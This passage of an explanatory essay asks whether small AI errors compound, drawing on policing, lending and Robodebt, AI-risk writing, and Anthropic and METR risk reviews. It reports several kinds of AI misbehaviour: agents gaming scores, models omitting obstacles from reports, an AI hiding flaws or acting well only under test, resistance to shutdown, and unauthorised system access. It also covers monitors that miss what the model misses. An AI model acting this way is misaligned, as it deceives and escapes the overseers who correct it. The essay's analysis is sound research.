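Once the researchers controlled for other differences between the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on performance. The independent agents were also at an unusual disadvantage because the system joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent.

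The type of task mattered more than the reported amplification. In financial analysis, where agents could research questions separately, using a coordinator and workers raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, the same arrangement lowered the success rate from 57% to 28%.

### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

Checking an agent's work removes an error only if someone then corrects it. Software security shows how far correction can fall behind detection. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. By early November, VulnCheck reports, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Almost 12,000 of the findings came from the previous two months, when only 15 fixes were added.

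*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) covers this gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Experts also see repair as the bottleneck, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd).

These numbers overstate the true gap. Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own data in *Glasswing* and concluded that the data don't support some of the criticism. The record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software. The findings are also flaws in existing software, so they measure people's capacity to repair it, not how often agents make mistakes.

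A repair backlog follows the error recursion with a gain of one, because every unfixed fault carries over to the next day. If agents find 100 faults a day and people fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 a day. If agents get better at finding faults but people still fix 20 a day, it grows faster.

People also can't fix a problem they never hear about. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work than earlier models did. Added instructions reduced these omissions, but a supervisor who reads only the agent's report can't tell how many remain.

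### Practical conditions for deployment

The older systems suggest five conditions for letting agents work with little supervision.

Agents' work needs an outside check, like the one residents' reports provided in the policing model. This lesson applies well to programming and mathematics, but less well to reports and plans, which may have no reliable test. Self-review is a poor substitute for an outside check. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents periodically reviewed their work for signs of gaming the score, but on one benchmark this did not consistently reduce gaming and sometimes increased it.

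Independent reviewers should examine a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody has complained about. Monedo learned things from randomly approved loans that it couldn't learn from its ordinary records, and in Robodebt, appeals revealed little about false debts. Sampling should be cheaper for agents than for lenders, because a reviewer can examine an agent's decision without making a risky loan. If a fault affects 1% of actions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one action in 1,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000, so sampling is a weak defence against rare mistakes. Reviewers also need the original files, as the child-welfare workers had, because the agent's summary may omit the problem.

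Several checkers help most if they make different errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of mistakes, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 5% do when the second misses half of what the first missed. The evidence on correlated errors, much of which comes from language models, suggests that a second model is less independent than it looks. A software test or a person with access to other information is probably a better second checker. At the very least, one model shouldn't both produce and grade the work. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) warns that when one model does both, its grades rise while quality does not.

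Organisations should be able to undo what an agent does. As happened with the unlucky borrowers in Peru, correcting a record doesn't always undo its effects. Agents have an advantage because software can save earlier versions of files and memories. When Xiao and colleagues restored an agent's memory to a clean state, the remaining effect of the planted error fell by 70%. When they restored the conversation as well, it fell by 98%. But they knew where the error had entered and had a clean copy. An organisation would need logs of which later notes and files depended on the mistake. Even then, it couldn't take back a payment to a fraudster or a leaked password.

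Finally, agents should act no faster than people can review and repair their work. Robodebt showed how much harm an automated system can do before anyone stops it, and this limit matters even more for agents because they work so quickly. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a day, 1% of them share a fault and reviewers take ten days to notice, someone has to repair 100 changes. At 100 changes a day, they would have to repair ten. Slowing everything down would lose much of the benefit of using agents, so it makes sense to let them work quickly on drafts and files with saved versions, and to require approval before they send money, publish anything or delete the only copy of something.

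## Could small uncorrected errors add up to a catastrophe?

The number of small errors levels off if people keep removing a fixed share of them. The errors could add up to a catastrophe only if they weakened people's ability to correct them. Several researchers think widespread use of AI could have this effect, while others expect institutions to adapt as they did to earlier technologies. Decision systems in policing, credit and benefits provide some evidence for both views, but none of them ever threatened society's ability to switch them off.

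A numerical example shows how weaker correction can let errors grow without limit. Suppose a society adds one unit of error each year and removes 20% of the existing total. The total levels off at 5, where the society removes as much error as it adds. Now suppose each unit of existing error lowers the share the society can remove by 0.75 percentage points. The total still levels off, at about 6.7, where the society removes 15% a year. But if a war or a cyberattack pushes the total above 20, the society removes less than one unit a year, and the error grows without limit. The same would happen if the society kept adding more than about 1.33 units a year, which is the most it can ever remove.

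### How AI could weaken correction

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI will make measurable goals much easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report half of them. An AI system rewarded for reducing reports to 400 could earn the reward either by preventing 200 crimes or by making reporting so difficult that residents report only 40% of the 1,000.

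At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, Christiano expects people to need AI for that job too, and to judge that AI by another measurable stand-in. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for a while. Countries that slow down may fall behind economically and militarily. In Christiano's scenario, the system learns to influence even outside checks, such as the residents' reports that limited the error in the policing model.

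In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the *decisive* route, an extremely powerful AI causes the disaster abruptly. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment have already eroded trust when a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too divided to respond together.

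Her argument depends on each disruption reducing society's capacity to correct the next. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how damage could spread worldwide, but not why recovery would be impossible.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to malfunction. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Workers choose what to buy with their earnings, and governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, voting and consumer choice may continue but have less influence. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they tend to be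 less responsive to their citizens, whose taxes they don't need.

Efforts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their job, people keep their incomes but become dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

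Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes the risks worse. He expects people to organise, resist and change course, which could slow or reverse the trend. This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length and explain why it might fail. But they don't estimate how often it would fail, so Jedlička is right that the outcome they describe is only one of several.

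### Why institutions might keep up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability has little effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work. Factories had electricity for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, most tools that predict individuals' behaviour, such as the risk scores courts use, still use decades-old statistical methods.

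Slow adoption gives people time to find mistakes. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known when a warning would be useful. Institutions can also add protections after a failure. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices, and the response included new rules that halt trading during such falls.

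Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach *resilience*, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it, since nobody can prevent every failure. They recommend early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that AI may cause serious cumulative harm, such as greater inequality and a weaker press, but think this harm is unlikely to be existential.

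Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show that adaptation isn't automatic. Carmakers have a strong reason to improve safety because people can usually tell when a faulty car caused a crash. By contrast, researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes, and regulators have been slow to act. Wrongful loan refusals are similarly hard to see. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

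Some of their evidence on slow adoption is also getting old. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. At the time, agents could not complete tasks that take a person a week. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI will therefore resemble earlier technologies. Gradual change is weak evidence about what comes later. In the numerical example, a society whose error has settled at 6.7 has no sign that it would lose control above 20.

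### Would an AI that accepts correction improve?

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Christiano has argued that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more so, because an AI that wants to keep its users in control will tell them about its flaws and help fix them. Developers would then only need to get close to the right design, because the gain in the error recursion would be below one and later corrections would remove the remaining errors.

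Critics reply that the willingness to accept correction may itself be flawed. Suppose an AI has 100 flaws, reports 90 of them and hides the other ten. Developers fix the 90, but the ten remain unchanged after each further round of correction, which means they have a gain of one. Developers also can't directly measure *why* an AI accepts correction. An AI might obey its supervisor in every test but plan to stop if the supervisor ever tries to hurt someone it cares about. If that situation never comes up in training, nobody will discover the exception.

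*Corrigibility Transformation* points out that many partly learned goals, even ordinary ones, give an AI a reason to resist further changes, since a changed AI might no longer pursue them. It proposes converting nearly any goal into one that leads the AI to accept updates. Under the converted goal, an AI that accepts an update gets as much reward as it predicts it would have earned by preventing the update without giving up any reward, so it gains nothing by resisting. Developers would still have to make sure that the AI learned the converted goal.

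### What if the first serious failure is final?

On the decisive view, which Kasirzadeh attributes to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord among others, a single failure can cause a catastrophe without a long build-up of small errors. In Bostrom's best-known example, a highly capable AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes control of the world's resources and stops anyone from switching it off. One badly chosen goal is enough, even if every other system works well. If the chance of such a failure were 1% a year, it would be almost 40% over 50 years. Fixing loan models or benefit systems would not reduce that risk.

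In an interview with Wilbin, Max Harms argues that an AI vastly smarter than people would be catastrophic by default because we don't know how to steer it. He wants to stop the race to build one. If developers go ahead anyway, he proposes training the AI solely to be corrigible, which he considers a high-risk strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations don't give important decisions to systems that have failed at minor ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Christiano had already described how an AI could get around this safeguard. An AI that seeks influence has a reason to do well on every test, because people give more influence to systems that do well. It might misbehave only when people could no longer recover, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

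Christiano adds that correcting small failures well could leave people without any medium-sized failures to warn them. He thinks influence-seeking AI is plausible but doesn't know how often training would produce it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning further research might show that the true risk is zero.

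### What policing, credit and benefits can tell us

Much of the disagreement is about whether the errors are in the same direction, whether they are corrected as fast as they accumulate, whether the people and systems correcting them stay independent, and whether the harm is reversible.

Errors within one system often go in the same direction, as with a lender's lasting false rejections or Robodebt's false debts. Their direction is less consistent across systems. In the Baltimore policing simulation, the direction of the racial bias changed with the types of crime in the data. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires changes throughout society to reduce human influence at the same time, and they suggest a common cause, the pressure to replace people with more competitive AI. The older systems provide no test of this because they replaced only a few kinds of human decision.

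The speed of correction has varied widely. The forecasts in Jabri's policing study probably corrected themselves, but Zillow took months to stop buying homes and Australia took years to halt Robodebt. Those systems changed little while people were investigating them. AI models change much faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic now develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago.

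*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk will rise as models become more capable unless safeguards also improve. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report.

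Other signs suggest that correction may be falling behind. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

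A check loses much of its value when it depends on the system it is checking. Lenders have this problem when they test a model only on past borrowers, and Michigan's fraud reviewers may have had it too. With AI, the checker may also be another copy of the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing transcripts for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

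Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other incidents as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review those 9.2 million, so companies can hardly avoid automated checks. But Claude may overlook the same things when it reviews transcripts as when it produces them. In this case, the prospect of sharing data with an outside group helped reveal the gap.

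Outside groups still depend on the company for access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared confidential data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

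Much of the harm from the older systems could be at least partly reversed, though time spent in jail could not. The authorities could also always turn the software off, and it did nothing to prevent this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and concludes that the company could probably prevent catastrophic harm from most threats of either kind that arise when its own staff use the models.

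The analogy with older systems is weakest here. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that once AI systems do most of the world's work, people may be unable to reverse the change, partly because the systems would resist. Robodebt suggests that reversal could be difficult even without resistance from an AI. If the hope of savings helped keep that scheme going, a country that relied on AI to run its power grid or hospitals would have a much stronger reason to tolerate known errors.
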